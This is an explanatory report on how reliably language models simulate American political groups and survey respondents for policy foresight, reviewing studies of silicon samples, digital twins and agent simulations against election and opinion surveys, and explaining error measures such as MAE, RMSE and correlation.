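# How far language model simulations of political groups can be trusted for policy foresight

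## How a language model is made to stand in for a political group

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and picking one. It learned those likelihoods from an enormous body of writing by many kinds of people, including liberals, churchgoers, union members and retired farmers. A prompt that describes one kind of person therefore makes the model more likely to produce what that kind of person tends to write. Political scientists, pollsters and technology firms now use this to simulate survey respondents. They describe a voter to the model, ask a survey question and treat the reply as the voter's answer.

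*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) named the method silicon sampling. The study used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Models have changed greatly since then, so its scores are out of date, but most researchers still follow much the same procedure.

### From a survey respondent to a simulated partisan

Researchers usually start with a real person who has answered a survey. They take that person's age, sex, race, education and income from the survey data and, for political work, party and ideology. Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and added details such as church attendance and whether the person talks about politics with family and friends.

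Next they write the traits out as a persona, a text description of a person that the model has to answer as. A persona that states or implies a party is a simulated partisan. The wording varies a good deal. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, rotated among three formats from earlier work: a mock interview, a description addressed to "you", and a description in the first person. An invented example of the "you" format, with a question attached, might read:

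> You are a 58-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school and your household earns about $45,000 a year. You go to church most weeks. You call yourself a moderate and usually vote Republican. Your state is considering a $5 charge for driving into the centre of its largest city at rush hour. Do you support or oppose the charge? Reply with one of these: support, oppose, don't know.

The model returns a word, such as "oppose", and a script records it. Argyle and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 the opening of a sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and read off the probability that a given candidate's name would come next. They counted a probability above 0.50 for the Republican as a Republican vote. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, let the model reply freely and had another model sort the replies into answer categories.

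The script then moves to the next respondent, normally in a new prompt that contains nothing from the previous one. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, ran this process once for each of 1,500 adults whom the survey firm Verasight had polled in June 2025. Kumagae and Kaneko needed about 13 million prompts per model.

The last step is weighting. The people who write most of the text on the internet are not a representative sample of the electorate, so Argyle and colleagues took only the answers from the model and took the mix of people from a representative survey. The calculation is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), where V is an answer and B is a set of traits. The model supplies P(V | B), the chance of that answer given those traits, and the survey supplies P(B), the share of people who have them. Suppose 75% of a model's Democrats and 35% of its Republicans back a policy. With equal numbers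 of each, the topline (the result for the whole population) is 55%. With four Democrats for every six Republicans, it is 51%. Weighting corrects only the mix of people. If the model's Republicans answer differently from real ones, the topline will be wrong even if the weights are accurate.

Researchers have choices to make at each of these steps. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) lists four: the model, its randomness or reasoning settings, the style of the prompt, and the traits in the persona. Morris tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, more accurate by adding 50 real respondents' personas and answers to the prompt, but the average topline error rose from 4 points to 6. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the setup that was tested, and the same model may do better or worse in a different setup.

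The simulation also depends on the kind of model. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it continues in whatever voice the prompt sets up. An assistant model is a base model trained further to give helpful answers, often using human ratings, and this gives it a consistent manner that can show up in every persona. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of three open models (Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Olmo 3) on 59 economic questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2019. The base versions shrank the differences between groups, including Democrats and Republicans, to about 70% of their real size, while the assistant versions roughly doubled them. Companies do not release base versions of their strongest models, so nobody outside those companies knows whether the same contrast holds for them.

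### Synthetic samples, digital twins and agents that interact

A synthetic sample, or silicon sample, is the set of survey answers that a model produces under many personas, and it is meant to represent the group as a whole. Argyle and colleagues did not expect each silicon respondent to match the person whose traits it was given, but they expected the errors to average out across a large sample. The personas need not come from a survey. For example, *Anamnesis* (2026) offers a pool of 34,907 life stories for which a language model has guessed the demographic traits. Researchers can also skip personas and ask the model directly what share of Democrats would choose each answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that assistant models were generally better than raw ones at this kind of estimate.

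A digital twin simulates one real person. The researcher gives the model that person's earlier answers or an interview transcript, then checks the model's answers against others the person gave. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this with 500 respondents for each task. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for a whole population of demographic personas, which is closer to a synthetic sample.

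A generative agent-based model simulates people who interact over time. In older agent-based models, many agents follow rules written by the modeller, who observes how the group behaves. In the generative kind, a language model makes the agents' decisions. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts: a store of memories, a step that summarises them, a planning step, and a channel for messages between agents. The systems it reviews range from a sandbox town of 25 agents to simulations with more than 10,000.

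The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, does not count any of this as polling. Under its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, respondents are human beings, and researchers should not call AI-created data a "poll" or "survey".

### What policy foresight asks of a simulation

Foresight is an established practice in government. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* recommends it as a way to explore several possible futures and see how a policy would fare in each. The OECD's *Futures & Foresight* treats it as a complement to forecasting and does not attach probabilities to the futures it explores. Policy foresight with simulated publics is narrower because it explores how people may react to options that nobody has tried yet. For example, it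 might explore how Ohio's Republicans would react to the rush-hour charge, and whether they would come to support it if the money went to roads.

Simulations used for policy foresight can rarely be checked against what happens. A simulation of present opinion can be compared with a poll from the same week, and a forecast of a dated event, such as an election, can be compared with the result. But an option that no government takes up leaves no outcome to compare with, as Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf*, built a tool that lets policymakers change something in a running simulation and compare the branches that follow, at most one of which can ever happen. Success with polls or elections is therefore only indirect evidence that a simulation is useful for foresight.

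A simulation has to reproduce, among other things, the spread of opinion in a group, including which views go together in the same person. Suppose that 50 of 100 voters favour both a carbon tax and stricter gun laws, and the other 50 oppose both. A simulation that generates each answer independently can correctly report 50% support for each policy, while about half of its voters favour one policy and oppose the other, which no real voter does. A policymaker looking for a coalition behind a carbon tax without stricter gun laws would find one that does not exist.

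Kumagae and Kaneko tested for this problem in September and October 2026. They measured how far the hardest-to-match real respondents were from the nearest simulated one across 100 questions, then divided by the same distance among real people, so that a fresh human sample would score about 1. On the 2024 ANES, six models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored between 1.28 and 1.37. A crude generator that drew each answer separately from the human percentages scored 1.25. The generator used the human answers and the models did not, so it is more a reference point than a competitor. But no setting they tried, including larger models, beat a statistical model that also accounted for how pairs of answers go together. Simulated groups can be flattened, so that members differ from one another less than real members do, or caricatured, so that the group's distinctive traits are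 exaggerated.

Partisans also influence one another. People hear friends, opponents and party leaders discuss a new proposal, and their reaction a month later may look little like their first. Only the agent-based set-up tries to reproduce this. Agents that seem human enough individually will not necessarily behave like a real group once they sit in a network, but *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that most such work assumes, without stating it, that they will. An agent's odd reply becomes part of the next agent's prompt, and Taillandier and colleagues warn that small individual faults can grow across a population or collapse into an artificial consensus.

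The treatment effect of a message or policy is the average change it causes in an outcome, measured against a control group that did not get it. It is easy to confuse with statistical realism, which is how closely simulated answers match observed human answers, apart from any change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both on the same simulated answers, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either climate messages or none. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite predicted people's answers about as accurately as simple regressions did, but were about twice as far off in predicting treatment effects. The prompt that made the answers most realistic also increased the treatment-effect error in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

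These are small models, two of them from 2024, and stronger ones may well have smaller errors. But a simulation using any model can get everyone's starting opinion right and still mispredict how far an argument will shift it.

The word "interaction" has different meanings in two fields. In agent-based modelling, it means people influencing each other. In the analysis of experiments, it means an effect that differs by group. For example, if a message raises support by 6 points among Democrats and lowers it by 2 among Republicans, there is an interaction between message and party, even if none of these people ever spoke to each other. Evidence that a simulation handles one kind of interaction is little evidence that it handles the other.

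### How to read the error figures

Three statistics recur in tests of simulated publics, and they can give very different impressions of the same simulation.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a simulation's errors, whether its estimates are too high or too low. Suppose real support for a policy is 70% among Democrats, 50% among independents and 30% among Republicans, and a simulation gives 80%, 60% and 40%. Every simulated figure is 10 points too high, so the MAE is 10 points, but the correlation between simulated and real support is 1.

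Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so one large error counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same total. If real support in four groups is 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% and the simulation gives 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, the mean absolute error is 5 points but the RMSE is 10. The correlation is 0.98 even though the simulation is 20 points off for one group.

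Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together along a straight line. A constant shift, as in the MAE example, does not change it, and neither does stretching. If the simulation turns the real 70%, 50% and 30% into 90%, 50% and 10%, the correlation is still 1, although the gap between the parties has doubled from 40 points to 80.

The same thing happens with treatment effects. Three messages that raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points might show effects of 4, 8 and 12 points in a simulation. The correlation is 1 and the mean absolute error is 6 points. This simulation is excellent for a campaign deciding which message to try first, but badly misleading for a ministry that wants to know whether an information campaign will rescue an unpopular policy.

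Morris's test shows this pattern in real data. Across subgroups, GPT-4o-mini's answers correlated with the human ones at 0.93, but its overall figures were off by 4 points on average and its subgroup figures by 8. It put disapproval of Donald Trump among Black Americans at 85%, compared with 70% in the human sample. Two newer models, o3 and GPT-5, did worse on the same test. Verasight, which published the work, sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the result, but the figures still show that a model's answers can correlate closely with human ones and be several points off.

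Interpreting an error figure also requires knowing what it averages over. Morris's 4 points are an average over the shares of a population choosing each answer. Li and Ji report a mean absolute error of about 25 points for their models, but they average over individual people's scores on scales from 0 to 100. Misses in opposite directions don't cancel out in individual scores as they can in population shares, so the two figures don't show which simulation was better.

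## Synthetic voters compared with American election surveys

Researchers can test simulated voters against election surveys. The American National Election Studies (ANES) records the traits used to build personas, along with how people voted and how they feel about social groups. A researcher can leave the votes and feelings out of the persona and check whether the model predicts them. Researchers have done this with models from GPT-3 to Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

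### GPT-3 and three presidential elections

Argyle and colleagues judged GPT-3 by its "algorithmic fidelity", or how closely a model's output reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in real groups. They set four criteria. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Readers should be able to infer from an answer what sort of person the persona described. The answer should follow naturally from the persona. Across many answers, the links between traits, opinions and behaviour should resemble those in human data. They set no pass marks for these criteria, but asked for support that recurs across surveys, measures and groups.

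"Out of One, Many" (Argyle et al., 2023) used word lists to compare GPT-3 with American survey respondents. In an earlier survey, the respondents had each written four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 did the same under personas based on those people, and 2,873 other people then read the lists without knowing where they came from. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. They identified the writer's party correctly for 60% of the human lists and 53% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

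In another test, GPT-3 received eleven of a person's answers to the 2016 ANES and had to predict the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by only 0.026 on average. Positive and negative differences cancel in that average, so individual pairs could be further off.

In the best-known result, GPT-3's predicted vote matched the vote the person reported in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. Its training text ended in 2019, so it cannot have contained the 2020 result. GPT-3 put Mitt Romney's overall vote share at 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the survey. It put Donald Trump's at 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and at 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The error in overall share was largest in 2020, at 6 points, although GPT-3 matched individual votes most often that year.

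### What party alone would have predicted

A match of 85% to 89% is less impressive than it sounds because American voters are very predictable. In the 2012 ANES, 93% of Democrats voted for Barack Obama and 93% of Republicans for Mitt Romney, the highest party loyalty in the survey's history according to Abramowitz's *The New American Electorate*. *Party voting by partisan identifiers* (Old North State Politics, 2013) shows that weaker partisans in the same survey were loyal too, with at least 85% of partisans on each side voting for their party's candidate. The exception was pure independents, who lean towards neither party.

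A rule that predicts each person's vote from their party alone would have been about as accurate as GPT-3, which used ten facts about each person and scored 85% that year. This estimate assumes that one voter in ten is a pure independent, for whom the rule guesses at random. If 93% of the rest vote for their party, the rule is right about 89% of the time (0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 50%). If 85% do, it is right about 82% of the time.

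In 2012, GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, 85% of people who lean towards a party, 74% of weak partisans and 59% of pure independents. Predicting from party alone should have been right for about 85% of weak partisans, so the other facts in their personas seem to have made the predictions worse. Argyle and colleagues removed traits from the 2016 personas one or two at a time and found a milder effect of the same kind, in which including a person's state or interest in politics slightly hurt accuracy. Accuracy for pure independents was close to chance in all three years.

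In *Are Large Language Models (LLMs) Good Social Predictors?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) removed both party and ideology from the personas. GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, matched 90.8% of 2016 votes with the full persona and 61.6% without those two traits. A random forest, a standard statistical method that they trained on real respondents' votes, fell from 90.3% to 69.2%. Always naming the more popular candidate would have scored about 52%. GPT-3.5 therefore predicted votes better than that baseline from the remaining traits, such as age, race and churchgoing, but not as well as the random forest did.

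They then tried a task that didn't involve political parties. Several models had to predict nine attitudes and habits of 4,941 Americans in the Gallup World Poll from facts such as age, education and income. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and three small open models all scored exactly 50 on seven of the nine, including approval of the country's leaders. On this measure, 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, which is also the score a model gets by giving everybody the same answer.

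*Political-LLM* (2024) found that GPT-4o still needed personas with political traits to come close to the 47.7% Republican share in the 2016 ANES. Llama 3.1 70B also came close with those traits. Without them, GPT-4o skewed towards the party that won, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so even with them. This skew may come from reports of the result in the models' training text (data leakage) rather than from the personas.

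Language models can reasonably rely on party affiliation to simulate voters. It is the best single predictor of an American's vote, and pollsters use it too. But a presidential vote is close to the easiest case for this approach, because the candidates carry party labels. A model has much less information to base a prediction on when no party has taken a position on a proposal, such as a new rush-hour charge.

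### Feeling thermometers and false precision

A presidential vote is usually a choice between two candidates, so it gives less detail than a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Thermometer ratings also show whether simulated people vary as much as real ones. In 2023 a team of political scientists gave ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 Turbo, the personas of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES. They collected 30 sets of answers for each persona and analysed the ratings of 11 social and political groups.

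The simulated averages were fairly close to the human ones. They mostly put the groups in the right order from coldest to warmest, and every one fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a loose test, because the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of individual answers from their average, can be tens of points on this scale. When the team split the ratings by party and race, it found gaps of 10 to 20 points. For example, simulated Democrats rated liberals more warmly and conservatives more coldly than real Democrats did.

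Simulated ratings also varied too little on many questions, which makes a synthetic sample look more precise than it is. The 95% margin of error of an average is about 1.96 × SD / √n, where SD is the standard deviation and n is the number of respondents. If 400 real people rate a party and their ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error is 1.96 × 30 / 20, or about 2.9 points. If 400 simulated people give the same average with a standard deviation of 15, the margin is about 1.5 points. A survey would need 1,600 real people to reach that margin, but the simulated sample's smaller margin doesn't reflect any additional information about the public.

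The team asked how many partisans a researcher would have to survey to show that affective polarization, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, had grown since 2012. It had grown by 7.8 points in the human data (standard deviation 31.4) and by 12.5 points in ChatGPT's data (standard deviation 16.1). To have a 99% chance of detecting the growth, a researcher would need roughly 300 people based on the human data but only 33 based on ChatGPT's, so a study planned from the simulation would recruit far too few.

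*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) computed 95% intervals from GPT-3.5's thermometer ratings as if real people had given them. Only 3% of the intervals contained the real average, when about 95% should have. The intervals were too narrow and centred in the wrong place. Adding simulated respondents makes this worse, because it narrows the intervals without reducing the bias.

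Political scientists mostly want to know which traits go with which opinions. They can estimate this with a regression, in which each coefficient gives the difference in rating that goes with one trait while the others stay fixed. The team ran the same regressions on the human and the simulated ratings. About 48% of ChatGPT's coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So about 15% of all coefficients would have led a researcher to conclude that a trait goes with warmer ratings when it goes with colder ones, or the reverse. The coefficients for ideology matched the human ones best. Those for party were mostly too strong, and those for the other traits matched far worse.

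The results also changed over time. The team ran a simpler version of the prompt in April, June and July 2023. June's ratings were much like April's, but OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were cooler. Anyone tracking opinion with this set-up would have recorded a shift towards milder feelings that came from a software update.

### Thirty policy questions

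Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) complain in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later work has mostly cited that ChatGPT test as evidence that models get averages right. Their own test, reported in an unfinished draft dated January 2026, covers far more models and issues. It uses 30 policy questions, from abortion to tariffs, that the Cooperative Election Study put to more than 17,000 Americans in 2021. The abstract mentions 18 models, but the tables list about 30, most of them open models small enough to run on a single graphics card.

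All the models did better than always giving the majority answer, which by the draft's figures would have been right about 57% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku did best, with 72% of individual answers correct, and most of the others scored between 65% and 71%. The table gives results for five of the commercial models, with errors shown as medians across the 30 questions, in percentage points of support.

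| Model (year of release) | Individual answers correct | Topline error | Error, Democrats | Error, independents | Error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 69.9% | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 72.1% | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 70.5% | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (2025) | 71.0% | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | not reported | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

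These figures hardly changed over more than two years of new releases. The newer models tested here are the companies' cheaper ones, so their strongest models may do better. Some errors were also far larger than the medians, and GPT-5 mini was off by 61 points on one question.

The simulated results are more accurate for the whole sample than for each party because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean error was 10 points for the whole sample, but 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. The group errors average 21 points when weighted by group size, so about half the error disappeared when the groups were combined. A simulation that makes Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative can still come close to the overall survey result. Every model in the draft had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats.

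Shor and colleagues also compared the traits that predict real answers with those that predict simulated ones. On every issue, the models relied heavily on the persona's party and showed much less sign of using the other traits correctly. The researchers interpret this as stereotyping, meaning that a model gives the answer typical of the party regardless of the persona's other traits.

Keeping only the answers a model marks as high-confidence improves accuracy more for some models than for others. LG's Exaone 3.5 32B marked 40% of its answers as high-confidence and got 81% of those right, compared with 69% overall. GPT-5 mini marked 89% of its answers as high-confidence and got 72% of those right, barely better than its overall score.

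Some earlier studies and press reports have suggested that synthetic samples would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Black Republicans are a good test, since the survey had only 121 of them. The draft's figures, which cover only GPT-3.5 Turbo, don't quite support its conclusion that accuracy gets substantially worse for such groups. The mean error was 27 points for Black Republicans, 29 for white Republicans and 30 for all Republicans, so on these figures the model simulates Republicans poorly in general. The simulation does do worse for Black Republicans in a column labelled "majority", apparently the share of questions on which the simulated majority took the same side as the survey majority (50%, against 80% for all Republicans). But with 121 respondents, the survey figures for this group have a margin of error of up to 9 points.

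The order of facts in the prompt had a surprisingly large effect on the simulated answers. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents, in the same words, in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest toplines were at least 10 points apart. On an abortion question about rape, incest and danger to the mother's life, simulated support ranged from 21% to 41%.

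Those are the extremes of 100 runs, and most runs were much closer together. The standard deviation was about 2 points for a typical question and 4 for the abortion one. So two researchers who listed the same facts in a different order would usually get toplines a few points apart, and sometimes 10 points apart on the most sensitive questions. The draft has no repeat runs in a fixed order, so some of the spread may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers. It is also unclear how much of this carries over to newer models. Kumagae and Kaneko guarded against order effects in 2026 by shuffling the traits for every simulated respondent, so that no single order could tilt the whole sample.

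### When a model also writes the personas

All these tests based their personas on real survey respondents. Researchers without a suitable survey often start from census tables and have a model invent the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured how this affects the results. They drew 1,000 people per state from census data, with only their age, sex, race and state. Six open models then each wrote three fuller versions of every person: one with facts such as education, occupation and income, one that added personality, ideology and party, and one written as a free-form biography. This produced about a million personas.

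In one run, Llama 3.1 70B both generated the personas and simulated their votes in the 2024 presidential election. Personas based only on census data came closest to the actual state results. Each more detailed version shifted the simulated results further left, and with the most detailed personas Kamala Harris won every state, though Trump actually won 31. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, although the models' training data presumably included those results. The pattern also held when one model generated the personas and another simulated their votes.

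One possible reason is the wording of the personas. As they grew longer, their language became more positive, full of words like "love", "proud" and "community", with almost nothing about hardship. Added detail also changed answers to non-political questions. The simulated public came to prefer a greener car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. One model, Yi-34B Chat, instead tilted to the right when it simulated the 2020 election from the bare census personas.

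These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may give a less cheerful picture of the country. But every detail a model invents is a guess, and if the guesses share a slant, adding more of them makes a persona more slanted. Researchers who want more detail are better off getting it from real people.

### The same elections with a 2026 model

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to simulate voters in the three elections that Argyle and colleagues had used. Their personas gave race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party. Across nearly 11,000 respondents, individual accuracy stayed near 85%. The newer models roughly matched GPT-3 without party, the most useful trait, so there has been some progress. But the simulated vote shares of some demographic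 groups were still wrong by 10 points or more.

They then tried to repair these group errors. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because a model that misjudges a kind of voter does so on every run. Telling the model to be fair didn't help either, and could double a group's error. Adjusting Llama's internal activations also failed. Leaving some facts out of the persona did help. Removing gender cut Claude's largest error for men or women by 42%, and removing education cut its largest error for an education group by 64%, probably because Claude had been exaggerating how much those traits matter. But removing race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%. Researchers could learn which facts to drop only by checking against real votes, which don't exist for an untried policy.

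Correcting a model's overall survey results doesn't make its individual simulated voters realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the answers of six models until the share choosing each option matched the human share on every question in their ANES 2024 test. On their coverage measure, where lower is better and a fresh human sample would score about 1, the adjustment improved the models' scores only from about 1.3 to about 1.2. A statistical model that accounts for pairs of answers scored 1.09.

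Even models released in 2025 typically miss the overall results on policy questions by 6 to 10 points. That is accurate enough to separate a very popular policy from a very unpopular one, but a government seldom needs a simulation for that. For a policy with 48% or 55% support, the simulation can easily put the majority on the wrong side.

Subgroup figures are less accurate than overall figures, and nothing in four years of tests suggests that a larger synthetic sample would improve them, since the errors within a group mostly run in the same direction. This matters a good deal for simulated partisans, because policymakers who consult them usually want to know how Republicans or Democrats will react, and the overall figures make those subgroup estimates look more accurate than they are.

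Stability is the least settled of these questions, because the clearest failures come from GPT-3.5 in 2023. It is also the easiest to address. A researcher can use a fixed version of the model, shuffle the order of facts, repeat the run with several wordings and publish the spread of results. A result that holds across these variations may still be wrong, but it does not depend on one particular wording or order of facts.

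## Digital twins of real survey respondents

The personas in those tests contained about ten facts each, whereas a digital twin can be built from a long interview or hundreds of earlier answers. If simulated voters are inaccurate because the model knows too little about them, twins should be much more accurate.

### What "85% accurate" means

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known favourable result. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers put each transcript into a prompt for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and had it answer as that person. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American attitudes. The interviewees answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

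The twins gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. People also change their minds, misread questions or waver between "agree" and "strongly agree", and in this study they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time. Park and colleagues treated that as the most anyone could expect from a twin, so they divided 68.85 by 81.25 to get 0.85. This means the twins were 85% as good as the people themselves at reproducing the people's answers, not that they got 85% of the answers right.

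GPT-4o scored 0.71, or about 58% of answers right, when it had only a short demographic description of each person. The two-hour interview raised the score to 0.85, which is about 11 more correct answers in every 100. It also narrowed the gap in accuracy between ideological groups from about 12 points to about 8, the most encouraging result for simulating partisans. However, *AI-generated survey data*, a review of several such tests, notes that the interviews gave no advantage in economic games, where people decide how to share money or whether to trust a stranger with it.

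Digital twins can predict most individual answers correctly and still get the overall level of support wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a policy and their twins get 30 of the 100 answers wrong. If 15 supporters become opponents and 15 opponents become supporters, simulated support is still 50%. If all 30 mistakes turn opponents into supporters, simulated support is 80%. Individual accuracy is 70% in both cases. The error in overall support depends on how far the mistakes lean in one direction, which the 85% figure doesn't measure.

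A second dataset, Twin-2K-500, gave a similar score. It contains the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. Its creators reported that twins matched 72% of the answers withheld from the model, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by a team at Columbia University, points out that this early evidence covers a narrow set of well-known surveys and experiments, which may overlap with the model's training data. That data presumably excludes these people's answers, but it may include a great deal about how Americans in general answer the same questions.

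### Nineteen new studies of the same people

The Columbia team therefore ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on members of a US panel whose earlier answers they already had. The topics included attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The team registered its plans in advance and compared how people and their twins responded to the same tasks. This is a harder and more realistic test than the earlier ones, because buyers of twins want answers to questions that the person has not yet answered.

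The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's answers averaged only about 0.2, so differences between the twins accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation between the people. Even a perfect twin's correlation would be below 1, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again, but that inconsistency can't plausibly explain a figure as low as 0.2.

This result is compatible with the 72% and 88% figures, because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 90 people in 100 approve of a policy, a model that always answers "approve" is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the 10 who disapprove. Correlation measures how well the twins tell people apart, which they did poorly. They were also only modestly more accurate than the underlying model with no personal information. The personal data improved predictions of who would score higher than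 whom, but it did not substantially improve predictions of a specific person's exact answer or of the sample average, and the average is what a pollster or a ministry mostly wants.

The team described five distortions:

- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers follow from their group memberships more than real people's answers do.
- **Insufficient individuation.** Twins of different people are too much alike.
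- **Representation bias.** Twins are more accurate for some kinds of people than for others.
- **Ideological bias.** The twins' answers lean in directions that their humans' answers do not.
- **Hyper-rationality.** The twins reason more carefully and consistently than people do.

The most important finding for political use is that the twins worked better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Strong partisans' votes are the easiest to simulate, as tests with GPT-3 showed, but twins of people with firmly left-wing or right-wing views were less accurate about their other opinions and choices than twins of moderates. The study used models available in 2025, which leaves open whether 2026 models do better.

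### Pew's test

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the non-partisan Pew Research Center compared digital twins with high-quality polls. They concluded that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also varied with the AI model used.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, also found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal when real people were more divided. The second problem is dangerous for policy work because a minister who reads that almost everybody accepts a proposal has little reason to look for the people who object, and who may organise against it.

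Shor and colleagues, using short personas, and Pew, using digital twins, both found that language models have difficulty simulating Republicans. Richer information about each person does not seem to remove this weakness.

### Verasight's attempt to build the best synthetic poll

The most detailed account of how much extra information helps comes from Verasight, the survey firm that published the 2025 test of GPT-4o-mini. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, June 2026) describes four rounds of experiments. The title uses "digital twins" loosely, since each simulated person in the last and most ambitious round combined a census record with estimated political attitudes. That round therefore tested a synthetic sample with unusually careful personas, but it still bears on whether more information corrects the errors.

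In the first round, the 2025 test, the model predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Donald Trump approved of him. On a question about relaxing local zoning rules to build more homes, it put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

In the second round, the firm added turnout records, each person's view of Trump's tariffs, and an instruction to reason step by step, and it used GPT-5. Predictions of 2026 midterm votes improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse, and answers on immigration were badly off in every version. The third round used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 respondents on 52 questions, mostly on nonpolitical subjects such as health care and technology. The average error was 14.5 points.

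Morris and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why extra facts can make the answers worse. In an ordinary statistical model, researchers estimate from survey data how much each fact matters. A language model has learned from all kinds of text how facts about people relate to their opinions, but nobody has fitted that knowledge to the survey. If the model overrates a fact's importance, supplying it makes the answer worse. Qi and colleagues likewise improved Claude's simulated vote shares by leaving out gender or education.

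The fourth round, which the firm called THESEUS, was an attempt to give the method its best chance. It worked like this:

1. The team drew 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large census survey, with their age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. They used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source.
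3. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, read each profile, reasoned about it step by step, and gave the probability of every possible answer to 16 questions.
4. In one version, the team also asked the model directly how the whole country would answer, and moved the simulated total halfway towards that estimate.
5. They weighted the results to match the population, as in an ordinary poll.

The average error was 6.6 points, and it depended heavily on the question.

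| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skilled workers | 4.1 |
| Approval of new tariffs | 5.3 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Taxes, social spending or the deficit | 11.0 |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

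The simulation did well on the first two questions in the table. Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their real data to measure how much a poll of that size would vary by chance, and the simulation's errors on those questions were close to that level. But party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in answers to both questions, and pollsters have published thousands of results on them. The simulation did much worse on questions that involve a trade-off, a recent event or an idea that most people have rarely considered. A proposed rush-hour charge is more like the budget question than the presidential approval question, so a government should expect errors nearer 10 points than 2.

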